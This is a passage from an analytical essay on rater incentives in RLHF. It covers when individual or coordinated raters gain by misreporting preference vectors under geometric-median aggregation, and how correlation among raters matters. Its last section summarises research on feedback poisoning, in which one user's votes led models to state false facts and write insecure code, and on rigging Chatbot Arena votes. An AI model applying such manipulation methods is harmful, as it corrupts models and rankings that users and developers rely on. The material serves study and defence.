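The honest report pulls the median straight towards the target, which raises the weight on detail by more than it lowers the weight on caution. This reduces the cautious answer's lead by 0.00137, which is not quite enough for the detailed answer to win. The false report pulls the median along (1, −1), the direction that changes the difference between the two scores fastest. This reduces the lead by 0.00141, so the detailed answer wins and the rater's payoff is five times as large. A rater who cared only about distance would lose by lying, because the false report leaves the aggregate slightly further from the target than the honest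 one does.

The theorem still holds here, but it limits gains measured by distance between vectors, and this rater cares about the model's behaviour. Even an achievable set only 0.002 across contains aggregates that lead to different answers. Recruiting more raters shrinks the set, so a rater can change the answer less often, but they gain just as much when they do.

Lying helps the rater only if the cautious answer's lead is between 0.00137 and 0.00141. If the lead were smaller, an honest report would have been enough, and if it were larger, no report could have changed the answer. To know that lying was worthwhile, the rater would have to know the lead to within a few hundred-thousandths. If leads on prompts like this one were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rater could change the answer to only about one prompt in 700, whether by lying or by reporting honestly.

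A rater who cares about average behaviour over many prompts is therefore close to the smooth case, because the changed answers are a small and fairly predictable share of the total. The danger is greater when a rater cares about one particular answer, such as what the model tells people about their company. Random sampling also reduces the effect. If the original model gave both answers equal probability and the developer trained it with β = 0.1, the same lie would raise the probability of the detailed answer by only about 0.01 percentage points compared with honesty.

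### Raters who always want more

A rater who does not share the developer's KL penalty may have no finite target at all. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse this case with what they call an impact vector, which describes what a deployed model does instead of the weights it uses. In their setting, the model chooses between two answers to each question, and it chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Let d be the features of one answer minus those of the other, and let p(θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ chooses that answer. The impact vector is

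ψ(θ) = average over questions of d · (p(θ) − 1/2).

If the answers to a question differ by 1 in detail and the model chooses the more detailed one 70 per cent of the time, the question contributes 0.2 to the detail entry. A model that chooses at random has an impact of zero.

A rater's benefit from the model, compared with random choice, is the inner product of their preference vector with the impact vector ψ. Benefits are therefore linear in ψ, though not in the model's weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex set symmetric about zero, and that each impact inside it corresponds to exactly one weight vector, leaving aside directions that no question tests.

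Because the benefit is linear, the rater wants the aggregate to go as far as possible in the direction of their own vector. They would prefer a model with double the weights of their vector to one whose weights equal it, because it would choose their preferred answers more often, and doubling the weights again would increase this further. The theorem assumes that the rater's preference vector is the aggregate they want, but here it only describes how much they value each feature.

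Corollary 3 of the paper applies this to pooled training, where the developer fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons. It assumes that the training questions resemble those in deployment, that each rater supplies the same share of the labels on every question, and that raters choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the vector they report. The deployed model's impact is then the average of the impacts each reported vector would have on its own, weighted by the raters' shares of the labels. Each rater can consider their own part of this average separately, and reporting a longer vector in the same direction always increases their benefit, so no best report exists. Kleine Buening and colleagues had already shown that labelers can steer pooled training by changing their choice probabilities.

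But the possible benefit is limited, and raters with mild preferences have the most to gain. Suppose a rater's preferred answer to every question has a reward 1 higher than the alternative. An honest rater chooses it 73 per cent of the time and contributes 0.23 per question to the average of p − 1/2, before weighting by their share of the labels. If they always chose it, they would contribute 0.5, so exaggeration can slightly more than double their influence. With a gap of 4, honest choices already contribute 0.48, and exaggeration adds only 4 per cent.

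How much this matters depends on how much raters differ in the strength of their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a vector to each participant in four datasets. Participants differed mostly in strength in the data on kidney allocation and food donation, but they also differed in direction in the data on self-driving cars and language model responses.

By Corollary 4 of the paper, when honest raters strongly prefer one answer to every question, the outcome is close to what it would be if they always chose their preferred answer. The difference shrinks exponentially as the reward gaps grow. In the limit where raters always choose their preferred answer, pooled training is strategyproof because it amounts to letting a randomly chosen rater decide each question.

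Corollary 3 does not cover the geometric median, but a rater can gain by exaggerating there for a similar reason. Suppose the reward gaps between answers are small and the differences between the answers' features are spread evenly over all directions. Choice probabilities then change almost in proportion to the gaps, so a rater's benefit is roughly proportional to the inner product of their vector with the aggregate vector. For example, suppose a rater values detail and is indifferent to caution, so their vector is (1, 0), while the other raters' median is (1, 1).

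An honest report pulls the median straight down, from (1, 1) towards (1, 0). This lowers the weight on caution, which has almost no effect on the rater's benefit, and leaves the weight on detail unchanged. Reporting (100, 0) pulls the median almost directly to the right, raising the weight on detail by nearly as much as the rater can move the median. As when rater A answered too decisively, exaggerating changes the direction of the pull. It gets the rater nearly all the available benefit, compared with almost none from an honest report, even though it leaves the median further from (1, 0).

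## What changes when honest raters' reports are correlated?

Theorem 2 assumes that the other raters' reports are independent draws from one distribution. Raters who read the same guidelines, train with the same contractor or ask the same chatbot for help may all lean the same way, even if they are all honest. Most correlation of this kind makes the reward model less accurate without letting a rater gain more by lying. But correlation that splits the raters along one direction weakens the limit on that gain.

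### Guidelines, training and background

Some developers deliberately make their raters' reports correlated. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers collected labels for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. Coyne calls this the extension model of annotation, in which raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Raters are then meant to share a lean towards the designers' views, which would be an error if the developer wanted them to represent the public.

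It is hard to say how much correlation such training produces. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, raters agreed more after the developers clarified the instructions, but the developers had also discarded dissenting annotations, so the rise in agreement doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

Raters with similar backgrounds may also answer alike. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives 27.9 per cent higher than liberals. If a contractor recruits mostly from one group, the pool's ratings will lean the way that group's ratings do.

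These gaps can arise even when the groups have the same preference vector. If one group gives every response a lower score, the difference cancels when its members compare two responses. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed ratings of offensive and hateful comments with a statistical model that allows for each rater's general severity. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater trait had a reliable effect on its own, but some traits changed how raters reacted to particular features of a comment. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. Preference vectors would capture this difference, because they record how much weight a rater gives each feature. The patterns varied considerably between datasets, so a developer can't infer the correlation between raters' reports from demographics alone.

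### Raters who consult the same AI model

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, and 14 of the 44 had become suspicious because different workers' answers were so similar. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, said they used language models for open-ended questions. These figures are about written answers, and a rater who only has to click on the better of two answers has less reason to use a language model.

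In one experiment, raters chose an AI model's labels more often when they could see them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people per excerpt. Some of them saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81 and 87 per cent of them, depending on how the interface presented them. When the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8 to 38 per cent.

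GPT-4's suggestions also changed the overall results. People working alone found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 of 200 excerpts, while those who saw the suggestions found it in 19. Recruiting more people to review the same suggestions would not have removed that difference.

Raters who consult different AI models are still not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on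 average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

### What the proof takes from independence

In the proof of Theorem 2, El-Mhamdi and colleagues use independence to show that the median of the reports settles near the population's median. This requires the average of the raters' unit arrows to be close to its expected value. They get this from the Chernoff bound, by which the chance that an average of V independent, bounded numbers falls far from its expected value shrinks exponentially with V.

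They also use independence to show that the observed curvature matrix approaches H and changes slowly enough around the median. This step uses the fact that an average of V independent numbers has 1/V the variance of a single one.

The step that keeps reports away from the median does not require the reports to be independent. It adds up each report's chance of landing very close to the median. As long as each rater's report has the same distribution, this sum is an upper limit on the chance that any report lands there, however strongly the reports are correlated.

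Suppose raters work in teams of m, and their reports are correlated within teams but not between them. Correlation can multiply the variance of an average by at most m, and the Chernoff bound still applies if we first average within each team and treat the teams as the independent units. The proof therefore still holds as the number of teams grows. The limit α stays the same, but the developer may need up to m times as many raters for the variance steps.

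### How many independent raters is a crowd worth?

Survey statisticians have a formula for the cost of clustering, which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits to Kish (1965). If n raters work in teams of m, and the reports of two teammates have correlation ρ, the average of all the reports is as precise as the average of

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent reports. For 1,000 raters in 20 teams of 50 with a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 5.9 and n_eff is about 169.

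Adding people to the same teams barely helps. If each of the 20 teams grows to 500 people, the 10,000 raters count as 196 independent raters, and they can't count as more than 200 however large the teams get. If the developer instead recruits 200 teams of 50, the 10,000 raters count as 1,695.

A panel of AI judges is like a single team, but the correlation between its members tends to be much higher. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges, so the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges to check product labels, and found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Those 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. If raters pass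 on such judges' verdicts, hiring more raters adds no information beyond those verdicts.

Kish's formula is exact for averages of reports with equal variances, but it is only a guide for the geometric median, where the direction of each rater's pull is what matters. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the standard result that, for independent reports in a large crowd, the median's error is approximately H⁻¹ times the average of the raters' unit arrows. With many independent teams, the same approximation lets us apply Kish's formula to the median if we replace ρ with the average inner product of two teammates' arrows. When reports are normally distributed in five dimensions, equally spread in every direction and correlated at 0.1 within teams, this inner product is about 0.09 and the 1,000 raters count as 184. If teammates' views are alike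 only in their distance from the median, and not in their direction, the inner product is zero and clustering adds almost nothing to the median's error.

Correlation affects the estimate of the curvature matrix H less than it affects the median. A rater's vector contributes the same matrix to H as a vector at the opposite point across the median would, so a team's shared lean to one side has little effect on H. In the same normal example, the correlation between teammates' contributions to H is at most 0.1², or 0.01. The 1,000 raters are therefore equivalent to at least 671 independent raters for estimating H, and hence α.

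Correlation lowers the effective number of honest raters, but a strategic rater's influence on the geometric median stays roughly the same. Even if 1,000 honest raters are only as informative as 169 independent ones, each still pulls on the median with one unit of force, and so does the strategic rater.

The difference matters for a developer's priorities. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, evenly spread in five dimensions at distance 1, one more rater can move the result by 0.00125. If the 1,000 raters are independent, their median is typically about 0.04 from the population's. If they work in 20 teams and teammates' arrows have an average inner product of 0.1, the typical error is about 0.10, which is more than seventy times as far as one strategic rater could move the result.

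### A factor that every rater shares

The effects of individual teams average out when there are many teams, but the effect of guidelines that every rater reads does not. De Finetti's theorem makes this case manageable. Raters are interchangeable if every reordering of their reports is equally likely. If they are interchangeable and recruitment could continue indefinitely on the same terms, then there is some common factor such that the reports are independent draws from one distribution once its value is fixed. The factor could be the wording of the guidelines, a controversy in the news or the opinions of a popular chatbot. A real pool is finite, but the theorem is a good approximation if the pool is a small part of the population it comes from.

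Theorem 2 then applies to each value F of the factor separately, as long as the distribution for that value is smooth enough. The limit on the gain is 1 plus the skewness of H_F, the curvature matrix at the geometric median of the distribution for F. For each F, the chance that the gain exceeds this limit by any fixed margin tends to zero as the crowd grows, so the average chance over all values of F does too. The developer can estimate H_F by computing H from the reports, without knowing what the factor is, because the reports all come from the distribution for the F that occurred.

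A factor that adds the same vector to everyone's report moves the median by that vector. H depends only on raters' positions relative to the median, so neither H nor α changes. If guidelines raise every rater's weight on caution by 2, the reward model's weight also rises by 2, and a rater can gain as much by lying as before. A factor that halves every rater's distance from the median also halves how far one rater can move it, but does not change α.

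A factor that makes raters disagree more along one direction does raise α. Suppose there are five features and raters are at distance 1 from the median. In a quiet month, they disagree equally about all five features, and α is zero. In a month when the news is full of stories about chatbots giving bad medical advice, caution accounts for 0.9 of the disagreement and α is 72 per cent, as in the earlier example. If the two kinds of month are equally likely and a developer computes H from a mixture of both, caution accounts for 0.55 of the disagreement and α is about 6 per cent, which is too high for the quiet months and too low for the others.

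Mixing reports from different projects can also make the possible gain look larger than it is. Suppose one version of the guidelines raises everyone's weight on caution by 10, another lowers it by 10, and each project uses only one version. The mixed reports would look like two distant camps, with a possible gain of more than fivefold. But within any single project the raters form one camp, and α is zero if they are evenly spread.

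### Influences that reach only some raters

A shift that leaves α unchanged when all raters share it can polarise them when only half do. Suppose two contractors each train 500 of the 1,000 evenly spread raters. One contractor's training raises the weight its raters put on caution by 2, and the other's lowers it by 2. The median doesn't move, but caution now accounts for 81 per cent of the disagreement and α is about 35 per cent. One rater's reach along the caution axis grows ninefold, from 0.00125 to 0.011. The effect requires a shift that is large compared with the raters' own disagreement. If the contractors move the weight by only 1 in each direction, α is about 2 per cent.

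Copying an AI model has a different effect because the copied reports are identical. Suppose some of the 1,000 raters follow an assistant so closely that they all report the same vector, half a unit from the others' median. If 200 raters do this, the median moves 0.32 units towards the assistant's vector. It is then close enough to the cluster for the cluster to strongly resist sideways movement, and α is about 14 per cent. If 300 do it, the other 700 have a combined pull of about 270 units at the cluster, which is less than the cluster's 300, so the median is exactly the assistant's vector and no single rater can change it.

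| Influence on 1,000 evenly spread raters | Shift in the result | α | One rater's greatest reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.00125 |
| Everyone's weight on caution rises by 2 | 2 | 0% | 0.00125 |
| Half rise by 2 and half fall by 2 | 0 | 35% | 0.011 |
| 200 raters copy an assistant | 0.32 | 14% | 0.0016 |
| 300 raters copy an assistant | 0.5 | No lie helps | 0 |

So the size of the shift does not reliably show how strong the incentive to lie is. In the last row, a strategic rater can gain nothing, yet the result is the one opinion that 300 raters share, because the other 700 raters' views do not outweigh it. The 300 identical reports here are honest, and raters who agree in advance on what to report pose a separate problem.

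Correlation can also make a lie easier to plan. A rater who knows the guidelines, or who can ask the chatbot that everyone else is using, can predict the other reports with little effort. This removes one practical obstacle to reaching the theorem's limit, but it doesn't change the limit itself, which already allows for a rater who knows every report.

### How a developer could test for correlation

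The most direct check on incentives also works for correlated reports. A developer can compute α from the collected reports and check the four conditions of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' lemma, which does not assume independence. The result holds only for those reports, so the developer has to repeat the check if the guidelines or the contractor change.

To test whether teammates' reports are correlated, the developer can compare the average inner product between teammates' preference vectors with the average for raters in different teams. In 20 teams of 50 there are 24,500 pairs of teammates. If the 1,000 raters are independent and their vectors are evenly spread in five dimensions, the teammates' average will typically differ from zero by only about 0.003, so even a correlation of 0.01 would be detectable. The developer should give all teams a similar mix of questions, because teammates' fitted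 vectors may otherwise resemble each other only because the same questions distorted them in the same way.

To see how much the correlation matters, the developer can repeatedly draw whole teams at random, with replacement, and recompute the median and α each time. The spread of the results reflects the differences between teams, which resampling individual raters would understate. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018), which covers the geometric median, suggests this kind of bootstrap for small samples but notes that more practical experience with it is needed.

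Comparing α within teams with α across the whole pool helps to locate the cause. In the example with two contractors, α is zero within each contractor's group and 35 per cent for both together. If the developer assigned raters to contractors at random, a gap that large must come from the training rather than the raters' own views. Moving both groups' vectors to a common centre would bring α back to about zero, but the developer would still not know where the centre should be, because either contractor's training, or both, could be biased.

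Comparing teams within the pool can't reveal a factor that affects the whole pool equally. To detect such a factor, the developer has to vary it, for example by giving a random subset of raters different guidelines or by rewording the questions. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of prompts in the PluriHarms data that asked for the same thing in different words, and the same person's harm scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. If rewording moves most raters' scores in the same direction, the wording is a common factor and recruiting more raters won't remove its effect, whereas changes in all directions are closer to ordinary noise.

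Measuring the effect of AI assistance requires a comparison group of raters who work without it. Velutharambath and colleagues report that researchers try to prevent AI use with warnings, attention checks and disabled copy-and-paste, none of which is reliable. High agreement between raters can't replace the comparison group because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, showing several people the same suggestions raises agreement whether or not the suggestions are right. They found out how far the suggestions had moved the labels by comparing them with those from an unassisted group.

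## What changes when many raters are strategic?

Theorem 2 still holds if the other raters lie, as long as their reports are independent draws from one smooth distribution. That condition fails when raters coordinate on a common report or keep revising their reports in response to one another. A coordinated group can also move the median much further than a single rater can.

### Liars who act alone

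Suppose every rater sees the same forecast of where the median will fall and distorts their vector in whatever way they think will help. Each report then depends only on that rater's target and habits, so if the raters are drawn independently from one population, their reports are also independent. The theorem then applies to each rater, with α computed from the distribution of reported vectors.

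The theorem limits what one more rater can gain by lying, but it doesn't limit the bias from other raters' lies. If those lies are skewed in the same direction, they bias the result just as shared guidelines can.

A single rater gains nothing by exaggerating if the direction of their pull on the median stays the same. If every rater triples their distance from the median in this way, the median still doesn't move, but each rater can now move it three times as far.

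Raters who lie independently also cancel much of one another's influence. If 300 of 1,000 raters lie and their lies point in unrelated directions, their combined pull is typically about √300, or 17 units, compared with 300 units if they all agree on a direction.

### A group that acts as one rater

A coordinated group with a shared target, or one person with many accounts, behaves like a single rater with a stronger pull. Let f be the group's share of all reports. The group can put the median at any point where the other raters' average pull has length at most f/(1 − f) by having every member report that point. Reporting different vectors would not let the group reach any other points.

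For small steps δ from the others' median, the achievable set is approximately

‖Hδ‖ ≤ f/(1 − f).

This is the ellipsoid from the theorem's proof, with f/(1 − f) in place of 1/V. A larger f enlarges the ellipsoid without changing its shape. The limit on the strategic gain depends only on the shape, so the same α applies to a small group and to a single rater.

The absolute saving does grow with the group's share of the reports. In the earlier five-dimensional crowd, where one direction accounted for 90 per cent of the disagreement, a single rater with a distant target, among 1,000 raters, could save at most 0.0018 by lying. A group with 1 per cent of the reports could save about 0.018.

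El-Mhamdi and colleagues' proof requires the group's voting power to approach zero, because H describes the crowd's resistance only close to the median. If the group has a fixed number of members while the rest of the crowd grows, its voting power approaches zero and the theorem's limit holds. The proof also allows a group that grows as the square root of the crowd, such as 1,000 coordinated raters among a million. But if the group keeps a fixed share of the reports, its achievable set never shrinks, however many honest raters join. A developer would then have to check the resistance over the whole region the group can reach.

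In a polarised crowd, the ellipse approximation can be inaccurate even for a group with 1 per cent of all reports. Suppose such a group joins the four camps at (±10, ±1). The approximation implies that the group could move the weight on detail by about 10, all the way to a camp. Calculating with the exact pulls gives about 5.3, because resistance rises as the median approaches a camp. The crowd resists changes in caution 100 times as strongly as changes in detail at the centre, but only 28 times as strongly at the point the group can reach, so the formula for α at the centre no longer describes the group's position accurately.

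### How far a minority can move the median

A crowd with no polarised direction gives a simpler formula. Suppose the honest raters are all at distance r from their median and spread evenly over many dimensions. A coordinated group pulls in one direction. In many dimensions, nearly every honest rater lies almost at right angles to that direction. Once the median has moved a distance x, each honest rater is √(r² + x²) away and pulls back along the group's line with a force of x/√(r² + x²). The median comes to rest where

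(1 − f) · x/√(r² + x²) = f,

which gives

x = r · f/√(1 − 2f).

For small groups, the shift is close to f times r. A group with 1 per cent of the reports moves the median by 0.01r, and one with 10 per cent moves it by 0.11r. For larger groups, the shift grows faster than the group's share, reaching 0.47r at 30 per cent and 1.4r at 45 per cent. The formula has no finite value at 50 per cent.

Lying does not help this group because its achievable set is a ball, as it is for a single rater in an evenly spread crowd. The strategic gain is therefore 1 whenever the group has less than half the voting power, even though the group may have moved the result a long way.

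The strategic gain compares a false vector with a true one at the same voting power, so it leaves out what a person gains by reporting from many fake accounts when an honest person would report only once. Suppose the person's target is at distance r from the median of 700 honest raters. One honest report leaves the median about 0.999r from the target. The same report from 300 accounts leaves it 0.53r away, which is 1.9 times closer, although every account reports the person's true preferences. With 495 accounts, about 41 per cent of the total, the person could put the median exactly on the target.

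That does not mean a minority can put the median anywhere. Proposition 1 in El-Mhamdi and colleagues, which they credit to earlier work by Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw, rules this out for every arrangement of honest reports. The proof considers how the honest raters look from a distant point. If they all lie within distance Δ of their own median, then from a point D away their arrows all point back in roughly the same direction. Each one pulls towards the honest median with a force of at least √(1 − Δ²/D²). At a large enough distance, the honest majority's combined pull exceeds anything the minority can produce, so the median cannot lie there. Working out where the two forces could balance limits the median's distance from the honest one to

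Δ · (1 − f)/√(1 − 2f).

| Group's share of reports | Shift in an evenly spread crowd, in units of r | Limit for any crowd, in units of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 30% | 0.47 | 1.11 |
| 45% | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| 49% | 3.46 | 3.61 |

The two columns differ widely for small strategic groups because Proposition 1 also covers polarised crowds. If the honest raters form two equal camps almost on a line, a tiny strategic group can push the median from the centre nearly to one of the camps, a distance of about Δ. The two columns are nearly equal when the strategic group is close to half of all raters.

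Minsker (2015) proved a closely related result with the same constant. If at least a share 1 − f of the reports lie within distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within r(1 − f)/√(1 − 2f) of that point. Minsker's bound holds even if nobody knows which raters are honest. It also holds when a few honest raters have extreme views, provided f includes them along with the manipulators.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of reports that can move it without limit. For the geometric median this is one half, while for the mean a single report is enough. If fewer than half of the raters are strategic, the shift they can cause in the geometric median is therefore bounded, but a shift of 1.4 times the typical disagreement between raters could still change much of what a reward model rewards.

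### When everyone reacts to everyone else

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a possible vicious cycle among strategic raters. A rater's best lie leans towards the polarised direction, because the geometric median is easiest to move that way. If many raters tell such lies, the reported vectors become more polarised than the true ones. Raters responding to these reports then have more reason to lean the same way, until the reports contain almost no information about any other direction. The researchers infer this from the geometry of their proof and do not prove that the cycle occurs.

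For the paper's own four-camp example, though, the first few rounds can be calculated. Take a rater whose target lies in direction u, far outside their achievable set. Let p be the rater's pull, which moves the median by about H⁻¹p/V. The progress towards the target is then

u · H⁻¹p / V = (H⁻¹u) · p / V.

A strategic rater's gain is largest when p points along H⁻¹u, whereas an honest rater pulls along u. The best lie therefore reduces the pull in each direction in proportion to how strongly the crowd resists movement in that direction.

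Suppose there are 2,500 raters in each of four camps at (±2, ±1). The crowd resists changes in caution four times as strongly as changes in detail, so the best lie for a rater at (2, 1) is to pull in the direction (8, 1). If everyone does the equivalent from their own camp without changing their distance from the centre, the camps move closer to the detail axis, and the crowd resists changes in caution 64 times as strongly as changes in detail. The best reply is then to pull in the direction (128, 1). The table shows what one more rater with a target of (2, 1) could do at each stage.

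| What the other 10,000 raters report | Detail relative to caution in their reports | Furthest the extra rater can move the median | Distance the extra rater saves by lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their true vectors | 2 to 1 | 0.0011 | 0.00006 |
| Best replies to the true vectors | 8 to 1 | 0.015 | 0.0013 |
| Best replies to those reports | 128 to 1 | 1.4 | 0.11 |

The camps remain symmetrical, so the median of the 10,000 reports stays at (0, 0) throughout, no closer to any rater's target. But the median becomes easier to move, and after two rounds one additional rater can shift it more than halfway to a camp.

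A mild imbalance is enough to start the process. If the true ratio is 1.1 to 1, the reported ratio rises to 1.3, 1.9, 4.2 and then 19 over four rounds. But the process does not start in some polarised crowds. In the earlier crowd, with 80 per cent of raters on the detail axis and 20 per cent on the caution axis, each rater cares about only one feature. H⁻¹u therefore points the same way as u, and the honest direction is the best one.

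These calculations assume every rater finds the best lie and all raters revise their reports at the same moment. They also leave out the burdens of lying that El-Mhamdi and colleagues point to. In the first row of the table, the lie shortens a distance of about 2.24 by 0.00006, or less than 0.003 per cent. Almost any burden would outweigh that gain, which becomes noticeable only once nearly everyone else is already lying. But a tool that worked out the best report for every rater would remove much of the burden.

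The theorem also implies that if raters' targets are independent draws from a suitable distribution and everyone else is honest, a rater can gain by at most a factor of about 1 + α by deviating. For ordinary raters, the factor by which they can gain tends to 1 as the crowd grows. Honest reporting is therefore close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own report. This doesn't settle whether small departures from honesty die out or build up, but in the four-camp example they build up.

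There seems to be no published account of where this process ends for the geometric median. For averages, *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, a 2020 paper on people who misreport the data used to fit a line, gives a simple example. One person wants a result of 0.4 and another wants 0.5. Each may report any number from 0 to 1, and the result is the average of their reports, so honest reports would give 0.45. In the only equilibrium in which neither chooses at random, the first reports 0, the second reports 1, and the result is 0.5. The second person gets the result they wanted, and the first ends up twice as far from their target as if both had reported honestly.

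If each person in the same example can report only the truth or one of the two extremes, honesty becomes an equilibrium, because an extreme report would move the result past what that person wants. If small exaggerations are also possible, averaging leads each person to answer the other's exaggeration with a larger one until both reach the limit of the scale. The geometric median prevents this escalation, but raters can still compete over direction.

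### Why resisting bad reports is not enough

In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) corrupted some of the scores from panels of AI judges and measured how much the combined result suffered. Such panels usually average their members' scores. Their method, RoPoLL, uses the geometric median instead.

They used 13 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, to score responses from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, the Nvidia datasets described earlier, and from UltraFeedback, whose reference scores come from GPT-4. Each panel had three judges. The researchers then replaced individual judges' scores with four kinds of corrupted scores, at rates from 0 to 50 per cent, and measured the error against the reference scores.

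The results depended heavily on the kind of corruption:

- Extreme false scores, far outside the scale, ruined the average. With 40 per cent of scores corrupted on HelpSteer2, the average had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2.
- Scores set at random to the top or bottom of the scale on each attribute did less damage. At a rate of 30 per cent, one panel had an error of 1.45 with the average and 1.18 with the geometric median. The largest single judge, under the same corruption, had an error of 1.55.
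- When the researchers replaced scores with zeros or turned them upside down, the two methods performed about equally well.

With no corruption, the geometric median's error was typically about 1 per cent higher than the average's, and at most 6.4 per cent higher.

An error of 9.2 is still useless on a scale from 0 to 4. The error is probably this large because each panel has only three judges. If each score independently has a 40 per cent chance of being corrupted, at least two of the three scores are corrupted for about 35 per cent of responses. The geometric median gives no protection in those cases, as Acharya and colleagues point out. Even at a corruption rate of 30 per cent, this happens for more than a fifth of responses. A corruption rate below one half across a dataset therefore does not guarantee an honest majority on each item.

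The researchers also simulated larger panels under the worst corruption and found that the geometric median's error settled near

s · f/(1 − f),

where f is the corrupted share and s is roughly the typical distance of a competent judge's scores from the truth. This is close to the formula for a coordinated group. At 10 per cent the two give 0.11s and 0.11r, and at 30 per cent they give 0.43s and 0.47r.

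RoPoLL's experiments measure robustness, which is how far bad reports can move a result from the right one. An incentive guarantee compares what the same rater gains by lying with what they gain by reporting honestly. RoPoLL's corrupted judges follow fixed rules and do not choose their reports to move the result toward a target, so the experiments cannot show whether honest reporting would be the best strategy for a judge that did.

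A rule can limit the gain from lying without tolerating bad reports, or tolerate bad reports without limiting that gain. Suppose a developer always uses only the first rater's vector. Nobody can gain by lying, because the first rater gets exactly what they report and the others have no influence. But one bad report from the first rater ruins the result. The geometric median tolerates any minority of bad reports, but no single α limits the gain from lying in every group of raters.

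Research on robustness usually assumes an honest majority and a minority that may do anything. El-Mhamdi and colleagues instead assume that every rater wants to pull the result towards their own target. If that is right, there may be no honest majority, and it matters more whether each rater has a reason to lie.

Testing incentives directly requires searching for profitable lies, and a weak search gives misleading results. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review rules that neural networks learn from data, such as auction rules. Developers often train these rules to keep "regret" low, meaning the most that a participant could gain by misreporting. An and Du warn that the search may not find the best misreport, so a rule that looks safe in training may fail against a better search. They list incentive guarantees and robustness to strategic manipulation among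 the field's open problems.

### What people have done with feedback

Experiments and simulations provide the clearest evidence that strategic feedback works. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what one ordinary user could do to a language model that learns from users' upvotes and downvotes. The user could write prompts and vote on the responses, but had no access to the training data or the model. This feedback led models with about 7 billion parameters to state invented facts, repeat false financial news and write insecure code in later use. A few hundred interactions were enough, and the effect appeared under two training methods.

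In a preliminary experiment, the researchers put the false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user could not do. The trained model then chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions, but its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. A developer who checked only general test scores would probably have missed the problem.

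In that experiment, false examples made up 10 per cent of 2,000 training examples. Some of the false examples concerned an imaginary animal that the ordinary examples presumably did not mention, so close to 100 per cent of the feedback on that subject came from the attacker. A user's share of all feedback can therefore greatly understate their influence on a topic that others ignore.

The models in these experiments learned directly from individual votes, without combining users' preference vectors, so the results do not test the geometric median. If a developer fitted one vector to each user and took the geometric median, this user would have one unit of pull on the median, however many votes they cast. That protection depends on the developer recognising that all the votes come from one person.

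Public rankings of AI models face a similar problem. Chatbot Arena asks people to choose the better of two answers from unnamed models, then ranks the models from these votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated dishonest voting using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. They found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, a model rose 15 places with rigging, but only one place after about 27,000 ordinary votes were added.

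A few hundred votes are less than 0.1 per cent of the Arena's 1.7 million, but even a tiny shift in a model's score can change its rank if its neighbours have almost the same score. Although the formulas for the geometric median do not apply to the Arena's ranking, they also suggest caution about dismissing a small share of votes. A tiny shift in a reward model can likewise change which answer scores highest.

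*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) also found in an offline simulation that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking if the site had no bot protection or other defences. The researchers then worked with the Arena's developers on countermeasures that, by their analysis, make such an attack much more expensive. Neither study measures how often such attacks have happened.

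Some people may now have a financial motive to rate strategically. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post by Castle, which sells bot detection, describes a betting market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The market pays out according to the Arena's ranking at noon on 31 December. Someone with a large bet could profit from moving the ranking even if they don't care which model is better.

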